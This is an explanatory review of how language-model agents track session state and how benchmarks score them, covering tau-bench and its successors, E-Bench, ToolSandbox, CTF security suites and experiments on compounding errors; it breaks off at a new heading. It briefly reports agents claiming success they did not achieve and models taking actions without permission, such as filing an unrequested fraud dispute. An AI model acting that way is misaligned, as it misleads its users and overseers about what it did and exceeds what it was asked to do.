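# How language-model agents reason and decide in long, stateful sessions, and what this says about their success on security challenges

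## Session state and how agents are tested on it

A language-model agent is a large language model, such as GPT-5 or Claude, that repeatedly chooses an action and receives the result. Agents write software, handle customer orders and look for security flaws, sometimes over hundreds of actions. In a session that long, early actions change what later ones will do. Logging in gives access to certain pages, a request that worked a minute earlier fails once a quota is used up, and a submitted order can't be changed in ways that a draft could. Together, such facts make up the session state.

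Researchers use benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method, to measure how well agents handle session state. Some benchmarks simulate everyday services such as shops and airlines. Others are security tests, in which the agent has to find and demonstrate a flaw in a practice system. Anyone who has an agent's results on one kind and must judge how it would do on the other needs to know whether a good score in the simulated shop predicts success in the security test.

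### The loop, the harness and the context window

A language model on its own turns text into more text and then stops. The software around it, called the harness, makes it an agent. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) describes a basic loop in which the system takes in a prompt, calls the model, carries out the action the model has chosen, collects the result and repeats. The harness supplies the instructions, the memory and the tools, which are commands the model may call, such as a web request or a database query. It also determines where the system stores its state and when a run may stop, as *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) points out. The harness does not include the model's weights or the shop or server on which the agent works.

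Harnesses can change scores a good deal, so an agent's score should be attributed to the model and harness together. Gertler and colleagues cite a comparison on SWE-Bench Mobile, a set of 50 programming tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.5 solved one task (2%) in one harness and six (12%) in another. The counts are small and the two harnesses may not have used equal compute, so the sixfold ratio deserves little weight.

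The harness must also handle the limit on how much text a model can process at once, called its context window. Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, give their security agents a "scratchpad", a running text to which the harness adds each piece of reasoning, tool call and result. When the scratchpad grows too long, the agent must summarise its earlier findings. The harness of *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), an agent benchmark, checks for this overflow as a regular phase of its loop. A summary can omit an order number or the only line that reported an order's cancellation. Between sessions, everything is lost unless the harness keeps notes. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, wrote in a post quoted by VentureBeat that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before".

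### The state of the environment and the agent's record of it

Writers on agents use the word "state" for two things. One is the true state of the environment, such as which orders a shop's database holds and who has logged in. The other is the agent's own record, which consists of the text in its context window and whatever the model infers from that text.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents*, a survey, keep the two apart in their notation. They write a tool call as

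Exec(d, u; s) → (f, s′)

Here d is the tool, u the arguments the agent passes to it, and s the environment's hidden state at the time of the call. The call produces feedback f and a new state s′. The agent receives only f, so it must choose its next action from the session history and its own memory. Because the result also depends on s, the same call with the same arguments can succeed at one moment and fail at the next.

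*τ-bench*, the customer-service benchmark of Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), has this structure. The agent can read or change the database of orders or flight reservations only through tool calls. Decision theorists call such a problem a partially observable Markov decision process, and call the agent's estimate of the hidden state its belief. A language model's belief is usually only implicit in the conversation so far. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) accordingly treats the conversation history itself as the state from which the agent acts, which shows how easily the two meanings of "state" can merge.

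A fictional web shop shows how they can differ. The shop grants a discount only while a draft order is open. It allows at most ten units of a product per order and cancels any draft that exceeds this limit. An agent has to buy as many units as it can at the reduced price.

| The agent's request | True state of the shop afterwards | The agent's record |
|---|---|---|
| Open a draft order | Draft 4821 open | Draft 4821 open |
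| Apply the discount to 4821 | Draft open, discount active | Draft open, discount active |
| Set the quantity to 12 | Draft cancelled, discount gone | Draft open, 12 is too many |
| Set the quantity to 10 on 4821 | No open draft | Draft open, cause of refusal unclear |
| Apply the discount to 4821 again | No open draft | Draft open, discount perhaps faulty |

The shop refuses the last three requests because the draft no longer exists. Its refusal of the third request meant both that twelve units was too many and that the draft was gone, but the agent recorded only the first. The later requests therefore look sensible, since the order number is genuine, ten units is a legal quantity, and a discount that seems to have lapsed is worth applying again. The agent should have opened a new draft, applied the discount to it and asked for ten units. The example simplifies a mechanism in *VAST* (Wan,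 2026), a security benchmark in which a draft must pass through several stages in order and breaking a rule voids the whole sequence.

An agent with a faulty record may also report success in good faith when it has failed. Anthropic's guidance on evaluations therefore separates the transcript of a run from its outcome. An agent may end by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the database contains the reservation. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) similarly recommends designing harnesses so that ordinary code checks the real state instead of relying on the model's report.

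### Four abilities

An agent in the web shop has to discover the state and its rules, remember what it has learned, update its record after a change or an error, and choose a suitable action. *Compiling and Benchmarking Task-State Horizons for Embodied Agents* (Wang and Li, 2026) uses a similar division for simulated household robots but leaves out the choice of action. In its example, a robot has to put a lipstick into a bag. The robot may never search the drawers, it may forget which drawer it found the lipstick in, or it may return to that drawer after somebody has moved the lipstick.

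Wang and Li also measure these demands. They measure discovery by the fewest actions needed to reveal a hidden fact, retention by the number of steps between learning a fact and the last decision that depends on it, and updating by the number of facts that outside events make false during the task. Two tasks with identical sequences of actions can therefore differ greatly in how much state the agent must track.

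Discovery is harder in software than in a drawer, because the rules are hidden as well as the objects. The web shop might display its limit of ten only when a customer exceeds it. Wan warns that even with a full list of a service's addresses and parameters, an agent may not be able to discover every state change it needs to make. Some failures of discovery therefore result from information the task's designer left out.

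Agents get worse at retaining information as sessions lengthen. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of work on a computer desktop, includes tasks in which an agent must preserve constraints and intermediate decisions over hundreds of steps. The agents often kept this information only in compressed reasoning, so it may be unavailable at later steps.

*Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2026) directly tests how agents update their beliefs. It collected 100 cases from a text-based household simulation in which an agent had ignored what it had just observed. At three moments, the model was given yes-or-no questions about the household, and the experiment measured which answer it favoured. Before the action, the model favoured neither answer. After the action but before the result arrived, it strongly favoured a wrong answer, and seeing the result barely changed this. The paper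 calls this belief inertia. The agent in the web shop behaves the same way if it expects its change of quantity to go through and treats the draft as still active afterwards. Because the experiment included only cases where the agent had ignored an observation, it cannot show how common this fault is.

The same researchers then added a true description of the household to the agent's history, and the agent succeeded much more often. This test is useful because a failed run seldom shows which ability the agent lacked. An agent that reuses number 4821 may have forgotten the cancellation or never noticed it. If it succeeds when given the true state, its record of the state was at fault and its choice of action was sound.

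An agent can have a correct record of the session's state and still choose badly. In the retail part of *τ-bench*, a customer may modify a pending order only once. An agent may know this rule and the order's status but still make the customer's first change before asking whether they want another.

### Capture-the-flag challenges

Most security tests of agents are capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, a format that began as competitions for people. The designer builds a system with a deliberate flaw and hides a secret string in it, the flag, which an attacker should be able to get only by exploiting the flaw. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has run agents on a private suite of 71 such tasks that range from trivial to expert level. Bouchari and colleagues use 30 challenges built as small web applications. Each application runs in isolation, and the agent receives only its address. A run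 ends when the agent prints the flag, gives up or reaches 50 iterations.

The flag makes scoring simple, since nobody has to judge whether an answer is good enough. But an agent that completes five of six necessary stages gets the same zero as one that never logged in, and a failed run may have ended before the state of the session mattered. For this reason, Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from professional competitions, includes subtasks that measure partial progress.

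Some challenges need only a single request. For example, a page might return a protected record to anyone who asks for it by number, and an agent that understands this flaw can exploit it at any point in the session. A state-dependent challenge may contain the same flaw, but the request that exploits it works only after the agent has put the application into the right state, or only while that state lasts.

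Wan's benchmark creates this contrast deliberately by keeping one flaw the same and adding conditions that the agent must meet before reaching it. The simplest version takes one step. The next requires a valid session credential, and the third adds a business record that satisfies the application's rules. The fourth adds a draft that the agent must open, amend and finalise in the correct order, bringing the nominal count to six steps. In the last version, an error along the way voids the draft, so the agent must notice the loss and start a new one. Wan adds these layers programmatically and does not claim that real software combines them in this way.

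*Discovery or Memorization?* (2026) presents a benchmark of 132 business-logic flaws, which it defines by an application's particular policy over users, resources and workflows. No general pattern identifies these flaws, so an agent has to learn the application's intended rules before it can recognise a breach. For example, whether a customer should be able to apply a discount twice depends on the shop's policy.

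Timing also matters in a race condition, where the result depends on how a server interleaves requests that arrive almost together, and the useful state may last for a fraction of a second. Bouchari and colleagues list business logic and race conditions among the categories in which their agents kept failing, but their set has only three business logic challenges and one race condition challenge, too few to give a failure rate for either.

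### Repeated runs and long runs

Agents' outputs vary from run to run, so one success says little about reliability. Let p be the chance that a single run of a task succeeds, and let k runs be independent of each other. Two measures are in common use:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. If each run independently has a 60% chance of success, then for four runs pass@k is 97% and pass^k is 13%. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k for work such as customer service, where every customer needs a correct result. In a capture-the-flag challenge, one flag is enough and finding it proves that the run succeeded, so pass@k is the natural measure of what an agent can find when it can retry. A high pass@k in security and a low pass^k in customer service may therefore describe equally reliable agents.

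In practice, researchers estimate both measures from a larger number of runs. Eight runs, for example, contain 70 possible groups of four. If an agent succeeds in five of the eight, five of those groups contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^4 for that task is 5/70, or about 7%. The benchmark's score is the average over its tasks.

The short formulas apply to each task separately, not to a success rate averaged across tasks. GPT-4o solved about 61% of the retail tasks in *τ-bench* in a single run. If every task had a 61% chance of success and runs were independent, eight runs would all succeed only 2% of the time, yet Yao and colleagues measured a pass^8 of about 25%. Such a gap appears when tasks differ in difficulty. For example, an agent that always solves 60% of the tasks and never solves the rest has a pass@k and a pass^k of 60% at every k. The formulas also require independent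 runs, but Zhao (2026) notes in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that runs launched in one batch may succeed or fail together because they share infrastructure or produce nearly identical outputs.

A similar calculation applies within a single run. Let p now stand for the chance of getting one step right, and let the task consist of H steps that must all be right. The chance of completing it is p^H. An agent that is right 99% of the time at each step completes a task of 100 steps with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find the length at which the success rate falls to a chosen level s:

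H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For s = 50%, raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% makes the feasible task ten times as long, from about 69 steps to about 693. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) applies the same idea to time. If the failure rate is constant, doubling a task's duration squares the probability of success.

The compounding model assumes that steps fail independently, that per-step accuracy stays constant, and that the agent never repairs a mistake. It serves as a baseline. Sinha and colleagues themselves found that per-step accuracy fell as the task went on.

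Session state makes the last of these assumptions especially doubtful. Suppose that a purchase in the web shop takes six steps, that the agent gets each right 90% of the time, and that any error cancels the draft. One attempt succeeds with probability 0.9^6, or 53%. An agent that notices the cancellation and starts over once, with the same odds, raises its chance to 78%, while one that keeps sending requests to the cancelled draft stays at 53%, however many steps it has left.

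## Benchmarks that check the final state of a simulated service

An agent can mistakenly report success, so some benchmarks check the service's database instead of relying on the agent's report. *τ-bench* scores customer-service agents this way, and later benchmarks have applied the method to phone support, music libraries and meeting calendars.

### From a seeded database to a score

Every run of a task starts with an identical copy of a database of invented records. For the retail part of *τ-bench*, Yao and colleagues created 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders. Seven of the agent's 15 tools change the database, and the rest look up records, do arithmetic or pass the customer to a human.

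The agent also receives a policy document with the shop's rules. The tools enforce some of them, such as by rejecting a payment method that isn't on the customer's profile. The agent must apply the others itself. In the airline part, for example, the number of free bags varies with membership and cabin class, but the booking tool accepts whatever number of paid bags the agent enters.

A second language model, GPT-4 in the original version, plays the customer, following an instruction that the agent never sees. In one task the customer wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves her more money and wants to be told both amounts. Under the shop's rules, the only correct outcome is that the database records the return of the bottle and nothing else changes.

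The run ends when the simulated customer closes the conversation or the agent has used up its 30 actions. Ordinary code then computes the score:

r = r_action × r_output

The first factor is 1 if the final database is identical to the correct one, and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain the information the customer needed, in this task the figures 54.04 and 41.64. An agent that returns the bottle but gets one of the amounts wrong therefore scores 0.

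The designers write down the correct database changes, but only the result of those changes counts. A benchmark that required the reference sequence would fail an agent that looked up the chair before the bottle or read the same order twice, even if it served the customer well. In *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward*, Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026) justify judging outcomes by noting that different sequences of tool calls can satisfy the same request. Comparing databases also takes no judgement, which is one reason *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses *τ-bench* to measure how consistently agents behave.

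The comparison only works if each request has exactly one correct outcome. If the instruction doesn't specify a payment method, the simulated customer might name a different card in each run, so two runs without mistakes can end with different databases. Yao and colleagues therefore wrote an instruction, ran an agent on it, removed any ambiguity the run exposed, and repeated this. They ran every retail task more than 40 times and inspected the tasks that the agent rarely or never solved.

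A matching database doesn't prove that the agent behaved correctly. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent that returns the bottle before the customer has confirmed breaks the policy but still leaves the right records. When the agent should refuse a request, the correct database is unchanged from the start of the run, so an agent that does nothing passes the database half of the check.

### *τ-bench* and its successors

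GPT-4o had the best results when *τ-bench* appeared in 2024, completing 61.2% of retail tasks and 35.2% of airline tasks in a single run. When Yao and colleagues removed the policy document, its retail score fell by only 4.4 points, to 56.8%, while its airline score fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. Most of its retail success therefore came from common-sense use of the tools, whereas the airline's rules are arbitrary enough that an agent has to read them. The retail score is weak evidence that an agent can learn the peculiar rules of an unfamiliar service, which it must do in business-logic security challenges.

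*τ²-bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom domain in which the customer can also change the state. The agent controls the provider's records, while the simulated customer controls a phone using 30 tools of its own, such as a switch for airplane mode. The agent can't see the phone, so it has to ask the customer to check or change its settings.

The designers built the telecom tasks from small faults. Each fault comes with a function that creates it, a function that repairs it and an assertion that the final state must satisfy, for example that the phone has service. Combining the faults gave 2,285 tasks, of which the benchmark uses 114. Code confirms that each task can be solved and that it stays unsolved until every repair has been made. Different end states can satisfy the same assertions, so this check is less strict than comparing whole databases. However, anything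 the assertions don't cover goes unchecked, including changes nobody asked for.

At launch, GPT-4.1 solved 74% of the retail tasks, 56% of the airline tasks and 34% of the telecom tasks. Success was close to zero on telecom tasks that needed more than seven actions.

The simulated customer causes some of the failures in these benchmarks. Barres and colleagues had two annotators review each conversation in a sample where GPT-4.1 played both the agent and the customer. The annotators found customer errors in 47% of the airline conversations, 40% of the retail ones and 16% of the telecom ones. Most were harmless, but critical errors, which make the task impossible to complete, occurred in 13%, 12% and 6% respectively. The telecom customer is more reliable because its tools and the state of its phone limit what it can do.

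These rates limit the scores an agent can achieve. If critical errors occur at random in 13% of airline runs, even a perfect agent succeeds only 87% of the time, and it succeeds four times in a row only 57% of the time (0.87^4). If the errors always occur on the same tasks, the limit stays at 87% however often the agent repeats them. A low pass^k can therefore reflect errors by the simulated customer as well as by the agent. Using a better model to play the customer would raise the limit.

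Reference answers and instructions contain errors too. When Yao and colleagues read 40 failed retail runs, they traced four to typing errors or ambiguities in the customer's instruction, and corrected the instructions. Translation can add more errors. Annotators for *SEATauBench* (2026), a version of the benchmark in Southeast Asian languages, had to look for translations that turned a "gift card" into a "credit card" or garbled a customer's ID. An agent that followed such an instruction would leave the database in the wrong state. In March 2026 Barres and Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, released *τ³-bench*, which includes corrections that users had contributed to the existing tasks. Scores from before and after the corrections are not strictly comparable.

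By then the older domains no longer separated the best models well. According to Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, a page on the newest text-based domain, frontier models routinely exceed 80% in a single run on the airline, retail and telecom tasks. The airline domain has only 50 tasks. At a true success rate of 80%, one run per task gives a standard error of nearly six points, so a lead of three or four points may be due to chance. If the customer still makes critical errors at rates similar to those of 2025, current scores have little room to rise.

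The new domain simulates customer support at a bank. Its rules are spread over 698 documents that the agent must search, and the average task needs information from about 19 of them. In one example, a customer disputes a transaction and asks for a higher credit limit. The policies for the two requests interact, so an agent that handles the requests in the wrong order leaves the database in the wrong state.

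GPT-5.2 had the best result at launch in March 2026, completing 25.5% of tasks in a single run and 9.3% in all four runs. GPT-5.5 later reached 37.4% and 20.6%, so the four-run score rose from about 36% of the single-run score to about 55%. Finding the documents was only part of the difficulty, since the best score at launch was about 40% even when agents received the relevant ones directly. Sierra reports that many models carried out the expected actions and then added others without permission, such as filing a fraud dispute in addition to ordering a replacement card.

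### Checks on side effects, events and turns

AppWorld, which Trivedi and colleagues published in 2024, tests explicitly for such unrequested changes. It simulates nine everyday apps with 457 functions, which the agent calls by writing and running programs. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) lists 750 AppWorld tasks in its comparison of benchmarks, each with tests that check the final state for the requested result and for unintended changes. These tests can accept harmless differences that an exact match would reject and catch harmful changes that a few assertions would miss, but only if the designers anticipate which changes are harmless.

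Building these benchmarks takes a lot of work. Chuang and colleagues report that AppWorld took 14 months to build and required about 60,000 lines of code for the simulated apps, 40,000 lines for the benchmark and 1,800 unit tests.

ToolSandbox scores events during the session as well as its result. *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use* (Hwang, Xuan and Kim, 2026) describes its 1,032 scenarios, which use 34 tools. Some scenarios test state dependencies, where one action has to come before another. The designers define milestones, which are events that must occur, and minefields, which are events that must not. A run's score is its similarity to the milestones, but it drops to zero if the run hits a minefield. An agent that completes most of a task therefore gets most of the credit, which it would not get if only the final databases were compared.

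Hwang and colleagues used ToolSandbox to compare memory methods, and also ran each model without added memory on 207 of the scenarios. GPT-4.1 scored 0.724 on a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.1 scored 0.701, and gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, scored 0.726. With so few scenarios, these differences are too small to rank the models.

The list of minefields also has gaps. In some scenarios, a necessary tool is missing and the agent should recognise that it can't finish. Hwang and colleagues found runs in which the agent called an irrelevant tool instead and still received credit, because nobody had listed that call as a minefield.

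The multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard has 800 tasks in four categories: basic, missing function, missing parameter and long context. An agent solves a task only if its responses and the state of the simulated service are both correct at every turn. This is stricter than a single check at the end, because an agent that repairs a mistake in a later turn still fails. Checking every turn also shows where the session first went wrong.

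Hwang and colleagues tested nine open models on 160 of these tasks. Without added memory, Google's Gemma 4 26B solved the most tasks (56.6%), and the smallest model, with two billion parameters, solved 13.3%. These results are weak evidence of how frontier models would perform, because the subset is small and the researchers didn't test the strongest proprietary models.

### E-Bench and its machine-made answers

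Writing tasks and correct answers by hand is slow. For *E-Bench*, Zheng, Zou and colleagues (2026) used language models instead. They built databases with about 76,000 rows in total for simulated versions of three Tencent products: a game, a music service and a meeting planner. Claude Opus 4.7, which could query a copy of the database directly and run code on it, then wrote the tasks. For each task, it inspected the data, chose and made a change, and wrote a request that would lead to that change. The difference between the database before and after the change became the correct answer.

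The agent under test can't query the database and has only the product's own tools. Each request gives a rule instead of a list. For example, a user might ask the agent to add "the unavailable songs in my favorites", and the agent must first find every song that fits. The benchmark excludes candidate tasks that changed nothing, so an agent never earns credit for doing nothing. The 323 remaining tasks change 25 rows on average and up to 221, and an agent that misses even one row gets no credit for the task.

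Zheng and colleagues checked the answers with three models that had the same privileged access as the task author. They kept a task if at least two of the three reproduced the recorded change. But one of the three was Claude Opus 4.7 itself, so if it reproduced the change, only one other model had to agree. This procedure filters out careless mistakes but is less effective when several models misread a request in the same way. In those cases, an agent that understood the request correctly would be marked as failing.

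Tencent keeps the tasks private so that developers can't train on them. This also means outsiders can't find wrong answers in them, as users of *τ-bench* did with that benchmark.

Kimi K3, the best of the 11 models in the main comparison, solved 73.8% of the tasks in a single run, 58.8% in all three runs, and 87.6% in at least one of the three. The table compares such drops from single-run to all-run success across the benchmarks.

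| Benchmark | Model | One run | Every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| *τ-bench*, retail | GPT-4o | 61.2% | under 25% (8 runs) |
| *τ-knowledge*, banking | GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 9.3% (4 runs) |
| *τ-knowledge*, banking | GPT-5.5 | 37.4% | 20.6% (4 runs) |
| Berkeley, 160 multi-turn tasks | Gemma 4 26B | 56.6% | 55.0% (3 runs) |
| Berkeley, 160 multi-turn tasks | gpt-oss-20b | 32.5% | 16.9% (3 runs) |
| E-Bench | Kimi K3 | 73.8% | 58.8% (3 runs) |
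| E-Bench | GPT-5.5 | 72.0% | 57.6% (3 runs) |
| E-Bench | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 34.5% | 17.3% (3 runs) |

The number of runs differs between rows, so the falls can't be ranked across benchmarks. The falls also have different causes. E-Bench has no simulated customer, and each run starts from a fresh copy of the database, so the variation comes from the agent. Hwang and colleagues ran their models with almost all randomness switched off, so Gemma's score may have stayed steady only because it produced nearly the same output each time. This makes it more striking that gpt-oss-20b's score halved under the same settings.

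Zheng and colleagues also let the agents write code that calls the product's tools. The average single-run score of the 11 models rose from 54.6% to 63.9%, and Claude Opus 4.8 took the lead with 81.1%. Scores rose by about ten points on tasks that required agents to filter or collect many records, and by under eight on tasks that depended on an exact threshold. This suggests that some of the original failures occurred because agents lost track of records in long lists. The size of the gain is uncertain because the two settings may not have covered the same tasks. For nine of the 11 models, the published pass rates with code correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 284, not 323.

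### A business scored by its balance

In Vending-Bench, from the company Andon Labs, the agent runs a simulated vending-machine business, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Its score is what the business is worth at the end, since there is no correct final state to check against. The successor, Vending-Bench 2, runs for a simulated year and scores the agent on its final bank balance.

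A balance needs no reference answer that could be wrong, and it has no maximum, so scores don't cluster near 100%. It also rewards an agent that recovers from a mistake, since later profits can make up for an early loss. But the balance combines many decisions into one number. A forgotten delivery and a badly chosen price both reduce it, and a loss early in the year leaves less to invest afterwards. Two agents with the same balance may have tracked their stock and orders very differently. Computing pass^k from balances also requires deciding how much money counts as success.

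### A state that a model infers

Chuang and colleagues at PayPal propose a benchmark without a database, because a simulated service takes a lot of work to build. Each task has a scenario that lists the customer's goal, the initial facts of the account and the expected final state. One language model simulates the customer and others simulate the tools. After each tool call, another model, the state tracker, reads the session and records what the database would now contain. At the end, a judge model checks this inferred state and the agent's messages against the scenario. The benchmark has 208 scenarios, 51 of them reserved for testing.

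This makes new tasks much easier to create, but the score now depends on several models being right. Three annotators checked 50 of the tracker's updates and found 92% correct. With a sample of that size, the true rate could plausibly be between about 81% and 97%. Errors don't necessarily accumulate over a session, because the tracker rereads the whole history each time instead of building on its previous answer.

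Chuang and colleagues report that the judge agrees with human experts more than 90% of the time. But the score depends on whether the agent completed the goal, and two experts and the judge all agreed on that in only 82.7% of conversations. They all agreed in 94.7% of conversations on whether the simulated tools or the customer had made something up.

Changing the judge shifts the scores considerably. GPT-5 completed 85.8% of the goals in the original setup and 75.8% when Gemini 2.5 Pro acted as judge. When Gemini also played the customer, the tools and the tracker, GPT-5 scored 86.6%. The five models tested ranked in the same order in all three setups, so the method can rank agents whose scores are some distance apart, but an absolute score such as 86% depends on which model is the judge.

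A more serious problem is that this design is least reliable when the session state is hard to infer. In the fictional web shop, a request for twelve units cancels the draft, but the shop's reply mentions only the limit of ten. A real database would no longer contain the draft, but a tracker that works from the same reply might leave it open unless the scenario states the rule. Because the simulated tools take their answers from the tracker's record, the shop would then accept the agent's next request, and the agent's mistake would go undetected.

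A small Qwen model completed 74.8% of the goals in conversations of one or two turns and 42.8% in those of five or more. Longer conversations are probably harder for the agent, but part of the drop could also come from the tracker or judge making more errors as the conversation grows.

### Failures that leave the same final state

The final state of the database seldom shows why a run failed. If the web shop has no order at the end, the agent may never have found the discount, may not have noticed that the draft order was cancelled, or may have noticed and given up.

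Yao and colleagues had to read the failed retail runs to tell such cases apart. After setting aside the four faulty instructions, they attributed a little over half of the remaining 36 failures to a wrong argument in a tool call or wrong information given to the customer. They attributed a quarter to choosing the wrong kind of action, and most of the others to completing only part of a request. One agent exchanged a single item when the customer wanted to exchange two, which used up the only exchange the order allowed. The final database is missing the second item's exchange, as it would be if the agent had forgotten that item.

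Changing the task can separate some causes of failure without anyone reading the runs. Barres and colleagues gave the agent control of the customer's phone as well as the provider's records, so it no longer had to work through the customer. On the telecom tasks, the success rates of two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, were 18 and 25 points higher than in the normal setup. In a separate test, the agents received the full list of correct tool calls and only had to carry them out with the customer. Both models again did better than in the normal setup, and o4-mini improved more than GPT-4.1. Much of the telecom score therefore measures how well an agent guides a customer, which a security challenge with no customer does not require.

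## Experiments on longer sessions and on an agent's own earlier errors

When an agent fails a customer-service task, the database can end up the same whether the agent missed a cancellation or noticed it and gave up. Long runs are even harder to diagnose because they contain more steps, more text and more of the agent's own mistakes. Several research groups have therefore built artificial tasks in which they can change one of these features and hold the others fixed.

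### A running total with the plan supplied

Sinha and colleagues give a model a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model receives one or more of the words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total that starts at zero. In one example, "alarm" is worth 88 and "coach" −31, so the total after the first turn is 57. In the next turn, the model receives "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32), and the total falls to −39.

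The model doesn't have to plan, because the words determine what it looks up next, and it needs no outside knowledge, because the dictionary stays in its context window. The task therefore tests only execution, which means carrying out known steps in order while keeping a running total, which is a very small session state.

Turn accuracy is the share of turns in which the model changes its previous total by the right amount, even if that total was already wrong. Task accuracy is the share of runs that contain no mistake up to a given turn. A model that writes 67 instead of 57 and then −29 gets the later turn right but has failed the task.

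The main comparison covered Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion. The models received one word per turn and had to answer without written reasoning. All but the smallest model of each family were almost perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Within each family, larger models stayed accurate for more turns. Greater knowledge can't explain this, because every model was given the same dictionary and did the same simple sums.

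Sinha and colleagues also tested the parts of the task separately. Models were almost perfect at looking up words and at adding two numbers, even over long runs. When models were given the numbers and only had to add each one to their previous total, accuracy declined slowly. It declined faster in the full task, so the main difficulty was updating the total while also looking up words.

### From accuracy per step to task length

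The formula that links accuracy per step to task length follows from the compounding model, in which a task of H steps succeeds with probability p^H. To find the length at which the success rate has fallen to a target s, set the two equal and take logarithms:

p^H = s

H × ln(p) = ln(s)

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a target success rate of 50%, ln(s) is −0.693. At p = 0.995, ln(p) is about −0.00501, which gives a length of 138 steps, compared with 69 steps at p = 0.99. The extra half percentage point of accuracy doubles the feasible length, although a test of single steps would barely show the improvement. When p is close to 1, ln(p) is close to −(1 − p), so halving the error rate roughly doubles the length. Raising the target to 90% reduces the feasible length to about 10 steps at p = 0.99 and 21 steps at p = 0.995.

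Mistakes that make further mistakes more likely have little effect on this formula, because H depends only on when the first mistake occurs, and until then the model has no mistake of its own to react to. Suppose the error rate is 1% per step until the first mistake and 5% afterwards. Compared with a constant 1% rate, the chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake is still 37%, but the expected number of mistakes rises from 1 to about 2.5. An agent that could have repaired a single mistake now has more to repair and is less reliable while doing so. Averaging p over whole runs would include the higher error rate after the first mistake and so underestimate H.

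If accuracy instead falls with length alone, H shrinks. If the error rate starts at 1% and grows by 0.01 percentage points per step, the model reaches the 50% mark after about 54 steps instead of 69. So it matters which of the two effects causes the decline.

### Separating earlier errors from length

Sinha and colleagues separated the effect of length from the effect of earlier mistakes by replacing the model's past answers with artificial ones in the same format and choosing what share were wrong. If every earlier answer is correct, any loss of accuracy by turn 100 must come from length. Comparing histories of equal length with different shares of wrong answers shows the effect of the mistakes.

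Accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start even when the history was fully correct, and it fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history grew. The paper calls this further loss self-conditioning. It proposes that the loss occurs because models are trained to produce a likely continuation of a text, and a text full of wrong answers is likely to continue with another. The experiment doesn't test this explanation.

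Model size helped with long sessions but not with errors in the history. Three very large models without reasoning (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters) were nearly perfect at turn 100 when their history was correct, but they still got worse as the share of errors in that history rose.

Reasoning made the larger difference. When Qwen3 models wrote out their reasoning before each answer, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even if every answer in the history was wrong. Reasoning also greatly increased how many words a model could handle in a single turn. The table gives the largest number of words that each model could add up with at least 80% accuracy.

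| Model | Reasoning before the answer | Words in one turn |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 | No | 6 or fewer |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | over 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 120 |
| Grok 4 | Yes | 384 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Yes | 432 |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 2,176 |

Each of these large models had only 20 to 50 runs per setting, so the results clearly show GPT-5 in the lead but can't settle the order of Claude and Grok.

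When the researchers read the reasoning, they found that the models didn't refer back to their earlier answers. The models may have recalculated the total from scratch, which they could do because every word and number was still in the context window. But an agent in the fictional web shop can't work out from its own requests whether the draft order still exists, because that depends on shop rules the agent may not know.

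Models lasted longer when they saw only the most recent turns, which contained fewer of their old mistakes. This remedy may not work as well in other tasks. Here a model needs only the latest total from the past, but a shopping agent that lost its early turns might lose the order number. Asking models to recheck their previous total before each answer was less useful. It helped Gemma models at first, but the extra text filled their context windows sooner, and the Qwen3 reasoning models made mistakes while checking.

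Sinha and colleagues read annotations of failed agent runs to see whether self-conditioning also occurs in more realistic work. They judged that about 20% of the failures resembled it in GAIA (general assistant tasks), 33% in WebShop (a simulated online shop), and 48% in ALFWorld (a text-based household). These figures rest on descriptions of agents repeating themselves. The study didn't change the agents' histories, so an agent may have repeated a mistake because the step was hard, not because it had made the mistake before.

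A wrong value can also persist without causing any new mistakes. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026), Qwen3-8B processed a ledger of 400 records without reasoning. For each record, it wrote a running count of the records processed, added two numbers and reported whether it had seen the record before. The count was never wrong in 20 runs (8,000 steps). Errors in recognising repeated records rose from about 0.2% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second, partly because the second half contained repeats from much further back.

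Serval then repeated the runs and raised one count in the history by ten. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number. When each later message began with the correct count, the model returned to it within two steps in all 20 runs. This failure would not lower turn accuracy, as Sinha and colleagues define it, because the model added one correctly every time.

Irrelevant text also disrupted the count. When a block of it preceded each record, the model gave a wrong count in all 20 runs, while the additions suffered little or not at all. In another set of runs with such text, 15 of 20 contained a wrong count, but none did when the correct count preceded each message. The model was small and answered without reasoning. The reminders came from an experimenter who knew the right count, and a harness could supply them to a real agent only if it could reliably look up the true state.

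### One request spread over several turns

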